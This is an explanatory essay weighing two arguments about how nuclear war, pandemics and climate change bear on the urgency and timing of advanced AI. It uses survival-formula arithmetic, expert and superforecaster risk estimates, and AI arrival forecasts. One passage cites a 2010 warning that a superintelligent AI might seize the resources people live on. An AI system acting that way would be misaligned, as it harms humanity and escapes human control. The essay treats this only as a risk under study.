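# Do nuclear war, pandemics and climate change make AI risk less urgent, or more?

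## Two opposite arguments from nuclear war, pandemics and climate change

Advanced AI, which nobody has built yet, means AI that matches or exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive work. AI risk is the chance that such a system itself causes a catastrophe for humanity as a whole. Nuclear war, pandemics (natural or engineered) and climate change are the main other dangers on that scale. Background risk is the combined chance of such a catastrophe from everything other than advanced AI.

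People draw opposite conclusions about AI from nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. Some make the pre-emption argument that AI risk can wait, because a war or a pandemic may strike before advanced AI exists. Others make the acceleration argument that the same dangers are a reason to build advanced AI sooner, since it could help humanity get through them.

The debate grew out of attempts to study all the possible ends of humanity together. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord told Andy Fitch in an interview that John Leslie's book *The End of the World* (1996) was the first serious attempt, and that Nick Bostrom then widened the subject beyond extinction. Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002) listed badly programmed superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability in practically every field, alongside nuclear war and engineered viruses. Bostrom also wanted superintelligence early, because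 it could help against the other risks. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at what was then the Singularity Institute, wrote through the 2000s about AI as both a danger and a defense against other dangers. Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues (2010), in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, warned that a superintelligent AI might take the resources people live on because it had other uses for them. They added that a well-designed one could help "avert long-term nuclear risks".

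Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) and Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) brought the subject to a wider public. On May 30, 2023, the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) made public a one-sentence statement. Its signatories, who included the Turing Award winners Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, called work against extinction from AI "a global priority alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". The statement doesn't specify how much effort each danger deserves or when advanced AI is expected to arrive.

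### The two arguments

The pre-emption argument has no standard text. A careful defender could put it like this:

1. Every year brings some chance of a nuclear war, pandemic or climate disaster that kills a large part of humanity.
2. Advanced AI does not exist yet and may be decades away, so one of these may well come first.
3. If one does, it will stop AI development, or set it back so far that today's safety work goes to waste.
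4. Money, talent and political attention are limited, and whatever goes to AI safety now does not go to dangers that could strike this year.

Therefore AI risk is less urgent than it looks, and most work on it can wait.

For the acceleration argument there is a short classic statement, in Bostrom (2003), *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. His main example of a competing danger was nanotechnology. With the more familiar dangers in its place, the argument runs:

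1. Every year brings some chance of a nuclear war, pandemic or climate disaster that kills a large part of humanity.
2. Advanced AI that works as intended would cut that chance sharply, for instance by finding cures or by advising governments on policy.
3. Somebody will probably build advanced AI sooner or later, so humanity has to face its dangers once, whatever the date.
4. Waiting adds more background risk than it takes away from AI risk.

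Therefore advanced AI should come sooner.

Both arguments start from the true premise that background risk is not zero. Defenders of pre-emption conclude that AI matters less, because humanity may never get as far as advanced AI, while defenders of acceleration conclude that it matters more, because advanced AI may be what gets humanity past the other dangers. Most of the disagreement is about the remaining premises. Bostrom concluded that superintelligence should come "with great care, as soon as possible", but he passed quickly over the hardest of these premises, which concerns how much delay to accept for more care.

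A person could accept both conclusions without contradiction, and so put off safety work while building AI faster, but the two conclusions undermine each other. The case for letting safety work wait depends on a long period in which another catastrophe could come first, and building faster shortens that period. An AI that protects humanity from wars and plagues also has to work as intended, and the purpose of safety work is to make sure it does.

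### How urgent, and how soon

The pre-emption argument is about how urgent AI safety work is, while the acceleration argument is about whether advanced AI should come sooner or later. These are separate questions. Someone who thinks safety work is very urgent may want advanced AI later, so that researchers have longer to prepare, or sooner, because a nuclear war could happen in any extra year spent preparing.

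Bostrom has leaned both ways on how soon superintelligence should arrive, but he treated safety as pressing both times. In a 2003 paper, he wanted superintelligence as soon as it could be developed carefully, and he held that the choice of its top-level goal was of the utmost importance. By the time of *Superintelligence*, he judged the risks of remaining in a world without AI to be low compared with the risk from AI itself. According to *Superintelligence 27*, a set of reading-group notes on the book, this was a big part of why he thought fast progress in computer hardware was broadly undesirable. Concern about AI risk doesn't always go with slower development, either. In 2023, Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei signed a warning about extinction from AI while running companies that were building ever stronger AI.

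### Hazard rates and survival

Both arguments involve a race between dates, so both need a way to turn a yearly risk into a risk over a longer period. The hazard rate, h, is the chance per year that a given catastrophe happens, if it has not happened yet. Suppose h stays constant. Cut a period of t years into n short steps. The chance of getting through one step is about 1 − ht/n, and the chance of getting through all of them is (1 − ht/n) multiplied by itself n times. As the steps shrink, that product approaches

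S(t) = exp(−ht),

where S(t) is the probability of reaching year t without the catastrophe.

Take a hazard of 0.25% a year, so h = 0.0025. Over ten years S = exp(−0.025) ≈ 0.975, which leaves a 2.5% chance of catastrophe. Over a century S = exp(−0.25) ≈ 0.78, and the chance of catastrophe is 22%. Simple addition would give 25%, which is slightly too much, because the later years are dangerous only if humanity has reached them. Hazards from independent sources do add up, so 0.25% could stand for, say, 0.1% from war plus 0.15% from pandemics. (These numbers are only an illustration.)

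The formula limits how much pre-emption can reduce AI risk. In an interview with Wiblin, Koehler and Harris (2020), *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures*, Ord estimated that if someone creates AI more intelligent than humanity, there is a 20% chance that humanity fails to stay in charge of its future. Even if we grant all the assumptions behind pre-emption, including that every background catastrophe ends AI development for good, a background hazard of 0.25% a year lowers that 20% only to 19.5% if advanced AI is ten years away, and to 15.6% if it is a century away. To halve the risk from AI that is ten years away, the background hazard would have to be about 7% a year, which means an even chance of a civilization-stopping disaster within the decade.

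The strength of the pre-emption argument therefore depends partly on how far off advanced AI is. In 2010, Yudkowsky and colleagues claimed only that nobody could rule it out within the next few decades, and it was then reasonable to assume a long wait. The more recent *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, from the research group Forethought, opens with the claim that there is a "serious chance" of AI far smarter than humans within the coming decade. For anyone who shares that view, the pre-emption argument is weak unless they also think the next few years are exceptionally dangerous.

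Hazard rates change over time. Ord (2024), in *The Precipice revisited*, judged that the risk of nuclear war had risen since his book, with Russia's invasion of Ukraine and a possible new arms race, while the risk from climate change was falling. When the rate changes, the sum of the yearly rates replaces ht in the formula, so a few high-risk years can add more to the total than a long low-risk period.

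We can also work backwards from a record of survival to an upper limit on the risk, as Ord does for natural dangers such as asteroids and supervolcanoes. *Homo sapiens* has lasted about 2,000 centuries. If natural extinction risk were 1% a century, the chance of lasting so long would be about two in a billion, so the true figure must be far lower, and Ord puts it below one in 2,000 per century. Bostrom pointed out in 2002 that nobody is around to observe the record of a species that died out, so a clean record may be weaker evidence than it seems. Even so, few people in this debate worry much about asteroids, and almost all the background risk in the coming decades comes from human activity.

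The backward calculation is of little use for human-made dangers. Nuclear weapons have existed for about eighty years. If the risk of a large nuclear war were 1% a year, the chance of avoiding one for that long would be exp(−0.8), or about 45%. The absence of such a war is therefore unsurprising even if the danger has been high all along, so estimates of the risk have to come from other sources.

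### Global and existential catastrophes

A hazard rate is of little use unless we know which event it refers to. In the main forecasting studies, a global catastrophe is an event that kills more than 10% of humans within five years. An existential catastrophe is human extinction or an equally permanent loss of humanity's prospects. The difference is whether recovery remains possible. Bostrom compares it to the difference between having your car stolen, which is endurable, and dying in a car crash, which is terminal.

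History has examples of endurable catastrophes. The Black Death killed between a quarter and a half of all Europeans in the 14th century, and Europe recovered. The 1918 influenza pandemic, one of the worst disease outbreaks of modern times, killed 3–6% of the world's population, which is below even the 10% threshold. Humanity has never suffered an existential catastrophe. The closest example is the extinction of the dinosaurs, which scientists link to an asteroid.

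Humanity could permanently lose its potential without going extinct. Ord described two ways to Fitch: a collapse that damages the environment so badly that the survivors remain foragers forever, and a totalitarian regime that takes permanent control of the whole world. Whether an event is existential can also depend on its size. Bostrom thought a nuclear exchange between India and Pakistan would not be existential, since humanity as a whole could recover from it. He was less sure about an all-out war between the United States and Russia, partly because the climatic effects were poorly understood and partly because nobody knows how well people reduced to stone-age conditions would survive.

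Climate change doesn't fit the definitions well. Its deaths would probably be spread over many decades, so it could do enormous harm without killing a tenth of humanity in any five-year period. A low estimate for a climate "catastrophe" in a forecasting study may partly reflect the five-year limit.

Arguments in this area often confuse global catastrophes with existential ones. Suppose the hazard of a global catastrophe is 0.25% a year, and one such catastrophe in twenty is existential. The existential hazard is then 0.0125% a year, or about 1.2% over a century instead of 22%. A defender of acceleration who compares the 22% with the existential risk from AI overstates the case for speed almost twentyfold, at least if only permanent losses count. The pre-emption argument depends instead on whether a disaster would stop AI research. Neither definition settles that, because a catastrophe could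 kill a tenth of humanity and leave the chip factories intact.

### State risks and transition risks

The distinction between state risks and step risks explains why someone might think that hurrying towards a dangerous technology could be safe. It comes from Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, and Ord took it up in *The Precipice*. *State vs. step risk*, a reference entry on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion site, notes that Nick Beckstead had already touched on it in 2013.

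A state risk grows with the time spent in a dangerous condition. Each year in a house with faulty wiring brings another chance of a fire, just as each year in a world with nuclear arsenals brings another chance of nuclear war. The only way to stop the risk from accumulating is to leave the dangerous condition or make it safer, which is a reason to act quickly.

A transition risk, which Bostrom calls a step risk, comes from passing from one condition to another, and people face it only once. A surgical patient, for example, faces the danger on the day of the operation, and having it in June instead of March does not by itself make it riskier. Before the first atomic bomb test in 1945, some Manhattan Project scientists worried that humanity faced such a risk because the explosion might set off a runaway reaction in the atmosphere. Physicists now know that this was impossible. The first deployment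 of a superintelligence would also carry a transition risk, and EA Forum treats AI as perhaps the clearest case.

In these terms, the acceleration argument is that background risk is mostly state risk, which accumulates with every year of waiting, while AI risk is a transition risk, which waiting does not increase. If advanced AI would end the dangerous state, developing it sooner would mean fewer years of exposure.

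The restatement is a little too simple. EA Forum associates state risks with natural dangers and transition risks with human-made ones, and concludes that most existential risk lies in transitions. Nuclear war is an exception because it is a human-made state risk. Engineered pandemics are a mixture, since each new laboratory technique is a transition, and each year in which many people can use it adds state risk. AI may be a mixture too. If companies run very capable systems for years without fully controlling them, each of those years carries its own chance of disaster.

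Waiting adds nothing to a transition risk, but it can still be useful. According to an EA Forum post, there is no general presumption for or against postponing a step, because it depends on what people do in the meantime. If the Manhattan Project had put off its test by six months, the delay alone would not have made the atmosphere any safer, but the physicists could have spent those months checking their calculations. Similarly, a delay to advanced AI would reduce its risk only if safety researchers used the time, while the hazard from nuclear arsenals would keep adding up either way.

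## How likely the other catastrophes are in the next few decades

The cost of a year's delay, and the chance that another disaster strikes before advanced AI arrives, both depend on the size of the background hazard. Nobody can measure it directly. For most of these dangers the evidence consists of probabilities that researchers have collected from specialists and practised forecasters, usually for a long period such as "by 2100". To turn a probability p over t years into a yearly hazard, we run the survival formula backwards:

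h = −ln(1 − p) / t.

A 5% chance over twenty years is about 0.26% a year, assuming the risk is the same every year. That simplification is fair for nuclear war but poor for climate change.

The estimates also concern events of very different sizes. A disaster that kills ten million people, about one in 800 of those alive, could badly disrupt industry. A global catastrophe, which kills more than 10% of humanity, would mean over 800 million deaths. For existential catastrophes, forecasters have mostly estimated the odds of extinction, the clearest form. Forecasters have also estimated the odds of deaths rather than industrial damage, so a toll in the tens of millions is only a proxy for industrial disruption.

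### Nuclear war

*Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest survey of nuclear specialists, a joint project of the Forecasting Research Institute and the Open Nuclear Network. The researchers asked 110 experts and 41 superforecasters, people with an outstanding record in forecasting contests, how likely nuclear weapons are to kill at least 10 million people before 2045, the centenary of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Participants typically spent nine hours on the questionnaires. The median expert said 5%, or about 0.25% a year, and the median superforecaster said 1%, or about 0.05% a year. A sample of the American public said 10%.

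Participants thought a violent conflict between Russia and NATO would triple this risk. The median expert saw a 25% chance that China would invade Taiwan by 2030, which would roughly double the risk, and a 25% chance that Iran would acquire nuclear weapons by then, which would raise it by half. The experts expected that adopting six policies together, including a secure crisis line between the leaders of nuclear states, would halve the risk. All these changes are smaller than the fivefold gap between the experts' and the superforecasters' estimates.

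Earlier surveys produced higher numbers, partly because they asked about smaller events. Williams and colleagues report that in the Lugar Survey of 2005, 79 security specialists estimated the chance of any nuclear attack within ten years. Their median was 20%, or 2.2% a year. No attack came, but this is only weak evidence against their estimate, since it implied an 80% chance of no attack.

The best figures for much larger wars come from the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 89 superforecasters and 80 experts made forecasts and debated them in teams from June to October 2022. The median superforecaster gave a 4% chance, and the median nuclear expert an 8% chance, that a nuclear war or other nuclear incident would kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2100. These come to 0.05% and 0.11% a year. For extinction, which the organisers defined as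 fewer than 5,000 survivors, the figures were 0.074% and 0.55%, or roughly 0.001% and 0.007% a year.

The experts thought about one in 15 nuclear catastrophes would cause human extinction, while the superforecasters thought about one in 50 would. Much of that gap may come from disagreement about nuclear winter, the theory that soot from burning cities would block sunlight and ruin harvests for years. Some participants believed that even a nuclear exchange between India and Pakistan could cause a catastrophic nuclear winter, while others doubted that a global nuclear war would. Those who thought extinction very unlikely also pointed out that a war between great powers would mostly hit the Northern Hemisphere and that some people live on remote islands or in the Arctic tundra.

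The two studies' estimates are hard to reconcile. In 2022 the superforecasters put the chance of a nuclear catastrophe that kills some 800 million people by 2050 at 1.83%. In 2024 another panel of superforecasters put the chance of one that kills 10 million by 2045 at 1%. Any catastrophe that kills 800 million also kills 10 million, so the larger one can't be more likely, and the five extra years explain only a little of the difference. So even the most practised forecasters' estimates are uncertain by a factor of several.

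### Pandemics

Unlike nuclear war, natural pandemics have a long historical record. According to Bridget Williams's *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, the tournament's teams searched that record for diseases that had killed more than 1% of humanity within five years, as the 1918 influenza did. They most often settled on a rate of 0.3% to 0.35% a year, which, if it continued, would mean a 20–24% chance of such a pandemic by 2100.

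Their own forecasts were far lower. For a pathogen that nobody has genetically engineered, the median was 3.6% among superforecasters and 8.1% among biorisk experts, or 0.05% and 0.11% a year. They forecast a lower risk mainly because of modern medicine, especially vaccines, antibiotics and disease surveillance. One team added that many of the worst epidemics had struck people with no immunity, as smallpox did in the Americas. In a connected world, that would now require a pathogen new to humans. Faster travel, new patterns of land use and older populations raise the risk, and the participants rarely explained how they had weighed these factors.

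Forecasters have almost no historical record on which to base estimates for engineered pathogens. For the same 1% threshold, the superforecasters gave 4% and the biorisk experts 10.25%, or about 0.05% and 0.14% a year. They disagreed about how hard it is to make a virus lethal and contagious enough to reach that threshold, and about whether anyone would use it. Many participants saw little military value in a pathogen because a state cannot aim it like a missile. Others thought that states without nuclear weapons might want a cheap deterrent, or that an apocalyptic group might not care whom it killed.

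*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, a more recent survey of 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity, provides a rough check on the 2022 biorisk experts' estimate. The specialists' median estimate of the baseline risk of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths was 0.3% a year, and they thought certain AI capabilities would raise it fivefold. The 2022 experts thought an engineered pathogen that kills 1% of humanity was about half as likely, at 0.14% a year, even though it would be about 800 times deadlier. The damage from epidemics varies enormously, but such a small drop in probability suggests that at least one panel's estimate is far off.

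Global catastrophes from disease are less likely in these forecasts. Williams reports that superforecasters and biorisk experts both gave a median of about 1% by 2100 for non-engineered pathogens, or 0.01% a year. For engineered pathogens, the superforecasters' median was 0.8% (0.01% a year) and the experts' was 3% (0.04% a year). The groups differed a hundredfold on extinction from an engineered pathogen, which the superforecasters put at 0.01% and the experts at 1%. The experts' 1% deserves little weight on its own, because only seven of them answered that final survey and the organisers had deliberately recruited some people with an interest in existential risk.

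### Climate change

A comparable number for climate change is much harder to give. Hadshar's breakdown of the tournament's results by cause lists AI, nuclear weapons, pathogens and natural dangers, but has no separate figure for climate. The superforecasters put the chance of a global catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 9.05%, and their medians for the listed causes add up to about 8%. That leaves about one percentage point, or roughly 0.01% a year, for climate change and everything else. This is only a rough indication, because the medians for separate causes need not add up to the median for all causes.

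Most of the worry about extreme outcomes concerns how strongly the planet responds to carbon dioxide. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations' climate science body, now puts the likely warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide at 2.5–4 °C. This range is narrower than before and makes very high warming less likely than it once seemed. But thawing permafrost could release methane, and in one climate model low clouds break up when carbon dioxide reaches about 1,300 parts per million, three times today's level, which adds another 8 °C. The modellers stressed how uncertain that result is. Luke Kemp and other researchers on climate risk have complained that such worst cases are "dangerously unexplored", so the lack of a credible path to extinction is less reassuring than it would be after a thorough search.

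Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from climate change at about one in 1,000 over a century. A separate group of superforecasters gave a 1% chance that humans will go extinct by 2100 with climate change as a necessary but not sufficient cause, which is as high as the tournament's median for extinction from all causes. The wording of the questions probably explains much of the difference. If a nuclear war that would not have started without a drought caused human extinction, one question would attribute the extinction to climate change and another to nuclear war.

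A yearly hazard describes the danger from warming poorly, whatever the right probability is. Suppose warming killed two million people a year for the rest of the century. About 150 million people would die, nearly twice the toll of the Second World War. The formula would not count this as a global catastrophe, because at most 10 million people would die in any five-year period, about an eightieth of the threshold.

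The formula also assumes that the risk in each year is independent of the others. But the planet's sensitivity to carbon dioxide is fixed, though not known exactly. If there is a 1% chance that it is disastrously high, most of the resulting harm would arrive late in the century, after decades of further emissions. Spreading that 1% evenly over the years would overstate the danger before 2050 and understate it afterwards. If advanced AI arrives in the next few decades, the direct annual hazard from climate change before then is therefore smaller than its average for the century.

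### Natural extinction

Survival so far gives much firmer evidence about asteroids, supervolcanoes and other natural dangers. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) uses humanity's 200,000 years of survival to find the highest plausible yearly extinction rate. At a rate of one in 87,000 a year, humanity would have had only a one-in-ten chance of lasting this long, so the paper treats that rate as a likely upper limit. It treats one in 14,000 as a near-certain limit, because the chance would then have been one in a million. Counting from the origin of the genus *Homo*, two million years ago, lowers the likely limit to one in 870,000, or about 0.0001% a year.

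They also tested Bostrom's worry that only survivors can study their own record. In their models, a species must pass some further step, such as developing language or science, before it can date fossils. A long history is still evidence against a high extinction rate, even if the step is slow and only lucky survivors reach it. If extinction were very common, most species that reached the step would have done so early, and their scientists would find a short history. When the step happens at random at a constant rate, the limit on the extinction rate shifts by less than a factor of two, however slow the step is.

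The inference fails if an intelligent species always takes nearly 200,000 years to produce scientists. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find this implausible, because some groups in Africa were making art and advanced tools 164,000 years ago, over 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread in Europe. Fossils of other species, which are less affected by the same bias, are also consistent with the limit. Typical mammal species go extinct at a rate of at most about two per million species-years, and mass extinctions happen roughly once every 30 million years.

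The limit covers only dangers that have not increased, and air travel might help a natural disease spread further today. Even so, anyone who thinks natural disease now has more than a one-in-1,000 chance per year of ending humanity must believe that modern conditions have made it at least fourteen times as dangerous.

### All causes together

The table compares the yearly hazards. The first row comes from the 2024 nuclear survey and the rest from the 2022 tournament. AI is included for comparison. "Experts" means specialists in the relevant danger.

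| Event | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| **Severe disruption** | | |
| Nuclear weapons kill 10 million | 0.25% | 0.05% |
| Non-engineered pathogen kills over 1% of humanity | 0.11% | 0.05% |
| Engineered pathogen kills over 1% of humanity | 0.14% | 0.05% |
| **Global catastrophe (over 10% of humanity)** | | |
| Nuclear weapons | 0.11% | 0.05% |
| Non-engineered pathogen | 0.01% | 0.01% |
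| Engineered pathogen | 0.04% | 0.01% |
| AI | 0.16% | 0.03% |
| **Extinction** | | |
| Nuclear weapons | 0.007% | 0.001% |
| Non-engineered pathogen | 0.0001% | 0.00002% |
| Engineered pathogen | 0.01% | 0.0001% |
| AI | 0.04% | 0.005% |
| Natural dangers | no figure | 0.00006% |

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the median expert in the tournament gave a 20% chance of a global catastrophe from any cause by 2100, and a 6% chance of extinction. The median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%. Ord's total in *The Precipice* is one in six, higher than either extinction figure, although it covers a full century and includes permanent losses short of extinction. He gave 10% to AI, 3.3% to engineered pandemics, 0.1% to nuclear war and 0.01% to natural pandemics, and his total also includes other and unforeseen dangers.

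The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* has the most recent figures. It reports the ninth wave of the institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, in which AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public considered two scenarios between May 19 and June 10, 2026. In the slow-progress scenario, AI remains a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid-progress scenario, AI can match or surpass the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. The median expert put the chance of an AI-related global catastrophe under slow progress at 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. Under rapid progress, the figures were 1%, 5% and 10%.

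These rapid-progress forecasts come to about 0.2% a year until 2050 and half that afterwards, so the experts expect the danger from AI to be greatest early on. Optimists and pessimists both argued that fast progress leaves governments and society less time to adapt, but they disagreed about whether smaller disasters would prompt protective rules in time. The median expert saw a 62% chance of such a disaster by 2050, meaning an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage.

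The median expert put the chance of a global catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 15% if progress is rapid. The Forecasting Research Institute also calculated what share of the total risk each person attributed to AI. The median share among experts was about 67% with rapid progress and about 30% with slow progress.

These forecasts imply a background risk of roughly 5%, or about 0.07% a year, whether AI progress is rapid or slow. With rapid progress, the total risk is 15%, and a third of that doesn't come from AI. With slow progress, if a 2% risk from AI makes up 30% of the total, the total is nearly 7%, which leaves about 5% from other causes. Medians don't strictly divide like this, and the panel's specialists know more about AI than about nuclear weapons or pandemics. Still, nothing here suggests that they expect advanced AI to reduce the other dangers sharply, as the acceleration argument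 requires.

The forecasters also disagreed about whether AI risk can be separated from other risks. Those who attributed a large share of the total risk to AI argued that AI is becoming so involved in every path to catastrophe that they could hardly imagine a catastrophe without it. Others rejected this and treated the main non-AI dangers as substantial risks in their own right. This disagreement affects what counts as "background risk". If a false alarm from an AI warning system sets off a nuclear war, one forecaster may count the deaths under AI and another under nuclear weapons, so they could report different shares even if they expect the same future.

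### How far the estimates can be wrong

There is no base rate for human extinction, and almost no record of nuclear catastrophe from which to estimate one. Some tournament participants used the statistical "rule of three", under which an event that has not happened in n years probably has a yearly chance below 3/n. For 77 years of nuclear weapons, this gives an upper limit of about 4% a year, which rules out very little. Others counted near misses such as the Cuban missile crisis, but had to guess how close each one had come to war. One team told the Forecasting Research Institute that the choice of base rate changed the result by a factor of ten or more.

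Even forecasters with excellent records can disagree widely about nuclear risk. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes eight such forecasters who, in March 2022, estimated the chance of dying from a Russian nuclear weapon over London in the following month. The highest estimate, 0.02%, was four million times the lowest, 0.000000005%.

The form of the question can matter just as much. When the tournament's organisers asked members of the public about extinction in odds ("1 in so many") instead of percentages, the estimates were roughly a million times lower. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement suggested that percentages lead people to pick numbers between 1 and 99. An employee of the institute replied that experts and superforecasters were probably less susceptible, though nobody had tested them. If the effect on them were a thousandth as large, it would still change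 their estimates by a factor of a thousand.

In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that four months of discussion, with rewards for persuasion, did little to change the forecasts of either the experts or the superforecasters. People who gave high estimates of the risk from AI also tended to give high estimates for pathogens and nuclear weapons, so part of the disagreement may be about how fragile the world is. Recruitment may also have contributed, since about 42% of the experts had been to an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and that movement has long taken existential risk seriously.

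The forecasts could be partly tested in 2025, when the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* found that both groups had underestimated AI progress. On four measures of that progress, the superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to what happened, and the experts 24.6%. The superforecasters had given AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts 8.6%. AI systems reached it in July 2025. Both groups were too optimistic about clean energy, and expected green hydrogen to be much cheaper by 2024 than it was.

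The experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate over all 38 questions, and their accuracy was not clearly related to their views of the long-term risks. The check therefore gives no reason to prefer the superforecasters' low numbers to the experts' high ones, but it does give reason to distrust the 2022 figures for AI and to take the panel's rapid-progress scenario seriously.

Some conclusions hold even if the estimates are ten times too low. On the tournament experts' figures, nuclear weapons and pathogens together have about a 0.16% chance of causing a global catastrophe each year. Ten times that is 1.6% a year, or a 15% chance within a decade. Even if every such catastrophe ended AI development for good, Ord's 20% risk from AI would fall only to 17% for AI that is ten years away. A tenfold error would not make natural dangers important either. Even the superforecasters' low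 figure for extinction from all causes is about a hundred times the upper limit on natural extinction risk that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues derived from the record of the genus *Homo*.

It is less clear whether advanced AI would arrive before a severe disruption. The experts' figures for such a disruption add up to about 0.5% a year, or a 5% chance within ten years and 14% within thirty. If the true rate were ten times higher, those chances would be 39% and 78%. Advanced AI would then probably still come first if it arrived within a decade, but not if it took thirty years.

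An error of this size could change the ranking of the dangers. In 2022 the superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were about twice as likely as AI to cause a global catastrophe by 2100, while specialists on each danger gave AI 12% and nuclear weapons 8%. Estimates of the existential risk from engineered pathogens differ by a factor of more than two hundred, from about 0.0001% a year among the superforecasters to 0.03% a year from Ord, who defines existential risk more broadly.

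## Whether a war, pandemic or climate disaster would stop AI development

The pre-emption argument holds only if the next great catastrophe comes before advanced AI, stops AI development instead of just delaying it, and leaves little AI risk for today's safety work to reduce. If each of these is as likely as not, given the ones before it, the chance that all three are true is one in eight.

### Which comes first

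By the survival formula, the chance that a catastrophe with hazard rate h strikes before advanced AI arrives in T years is

q = 1 − exp(−hT).

At a hazard of 0.25% a year, q is 1.7% if AI is seven years away and 7% if it is thirty years away. If any such catastrophe would make all of today's safety work worthless, an assumption that favors the argument, the work loses 1.7% or 7% of its expected value. Few projects are so marginal that a loss of this size would make them not worth doing.

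When hT is small, q is almost equal to hT, so q depends as much on the arrival date as on the hazard rate. Forecasts of that date made in 2026 differ by decades.

The later dates come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a survey from April and May. Respondents forecast when a commercial system would outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. The median expert saw an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree such a system exists before 2100. Assuming that happens, the median expert expected it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median date of 2047.

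In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) at the AI Futures Project expect it far sooner. On November 10 they gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028, unless somebody deliberately slows development. Their main evidence was an estimate by METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate and that AI itself accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues warned that they had written quickly and might have made modeling errors. Their earlier forecasts had also been too cautious. Three months before, even their most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance of this much AI-driven acceleration by November.

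Recent experience favors the earlier dates. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of actual progress and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated it the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. For example, in its spring survey, the Forecasting Research Institute asked how long a software task AI would complete with 80% reliability by the end of 2026, measured by the time a human expert needs. The median expert said 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Anthropic's Mythos model. Still, 18 months of fast progress on software doesn't prove that the remaining steps to advanced AI will be equally fast.

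The table gives q for several arrival dates, counted from the end of 2026. The middle row uses the combined rate of severe disruptions in the specialists' estimates, and the bottom row shows q if those estimates are ten times too low.

| Hazard per year | 2027 | 2033 | 2050 | 2065 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 0.25% | 1.7% | 5.8% | 9.3% |
| 0.5% | 0.5% | 3.4% | 11% | 18% |
| 5% | 4.9% | 30% | 70% | 86% |

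Someone who gives equal weight to arrival in 2027 and in 2050 gets a q of about 3% in the top row. Even that may be too large a discount on work done now, because other people will have two decades to do the same work if advanced AI arrives in 2050, but no later chance if it arrives next year. Counting today's work as three times as valuable in the 2027 scenario as in the 2050 one lowers the discount to 1.6%. For basic research that needs ten years to produce results, the adjustment raises the discount instead.

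### A ten-step estimate

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) made the fullest attempt to estimate how likely catastrophes are to derail AI. Their paper, *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, was an entry in a contest run by Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work. They defined "transformative AGI" as AI that can do nearly all valuable human work for less than $25 an hour, and they required its deployment at scale by 2043. They split this outcome into ten steps, estimated the chance of each step assuming the earlier ones had succeeded, and multiplied those probabilities together.

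| Step | By 2043 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithms for transformative AGI | 60% | 85% |
| AI learns faster than humans | 40% | not needed |
| Running costs below $25 an hour | 16% | 75% |
| Cheap, capable robots | 60% | 90% |
| Enough chips and electricity | 46% | 99% |
| No derailment by regulation | 70% | 90% |
| No delay caused by AI itself | 90% | 95% |
| No derailment by war | 70% | 90% |
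| No derailment by pandemic | 90% | 95% |
| No derailment by depression | 95% | 98% |
| **All steps** | **0.4%** | **41%** |

For war, they put the chance of a severe conflict by 2042 at 40%, and the chance that such a war would delay transformative AGI past the deadline at about 75%, which makes a 30% chance of derailment. Most of that risk came from a possible Chinese invasion of Taiwan. They first leaned towards about 30% for a war over Taiwan and 10% for a global war, then raised the total because a rival state might attack a country close to building AGI.

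They gave natural and engineered pandemics a 5% chance each of causing such a delay. They put the chance of a natural pandemic on the scale of 1918 at 18% within twenty years, but thought a quick vaccine might limit the damage, or the delay might be short. For a depression, they assumed a 10% chance over twenty years and, if one happened, a 50% chance that it would delay AI past the deadline. They cited the Great Depression, when American patent applications fell by more than 40% and did not regain their peak until the 1960s, although inventors kept producing new technology.

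Allyn-Feuer and Sanders called AI risk worth worrying about today. Their headline figure depends very little on catastrophes. The probabilities of the five technical steps alone multiply to 1.1%, and the total would still be below 1% without wars, pandemics or depressions.

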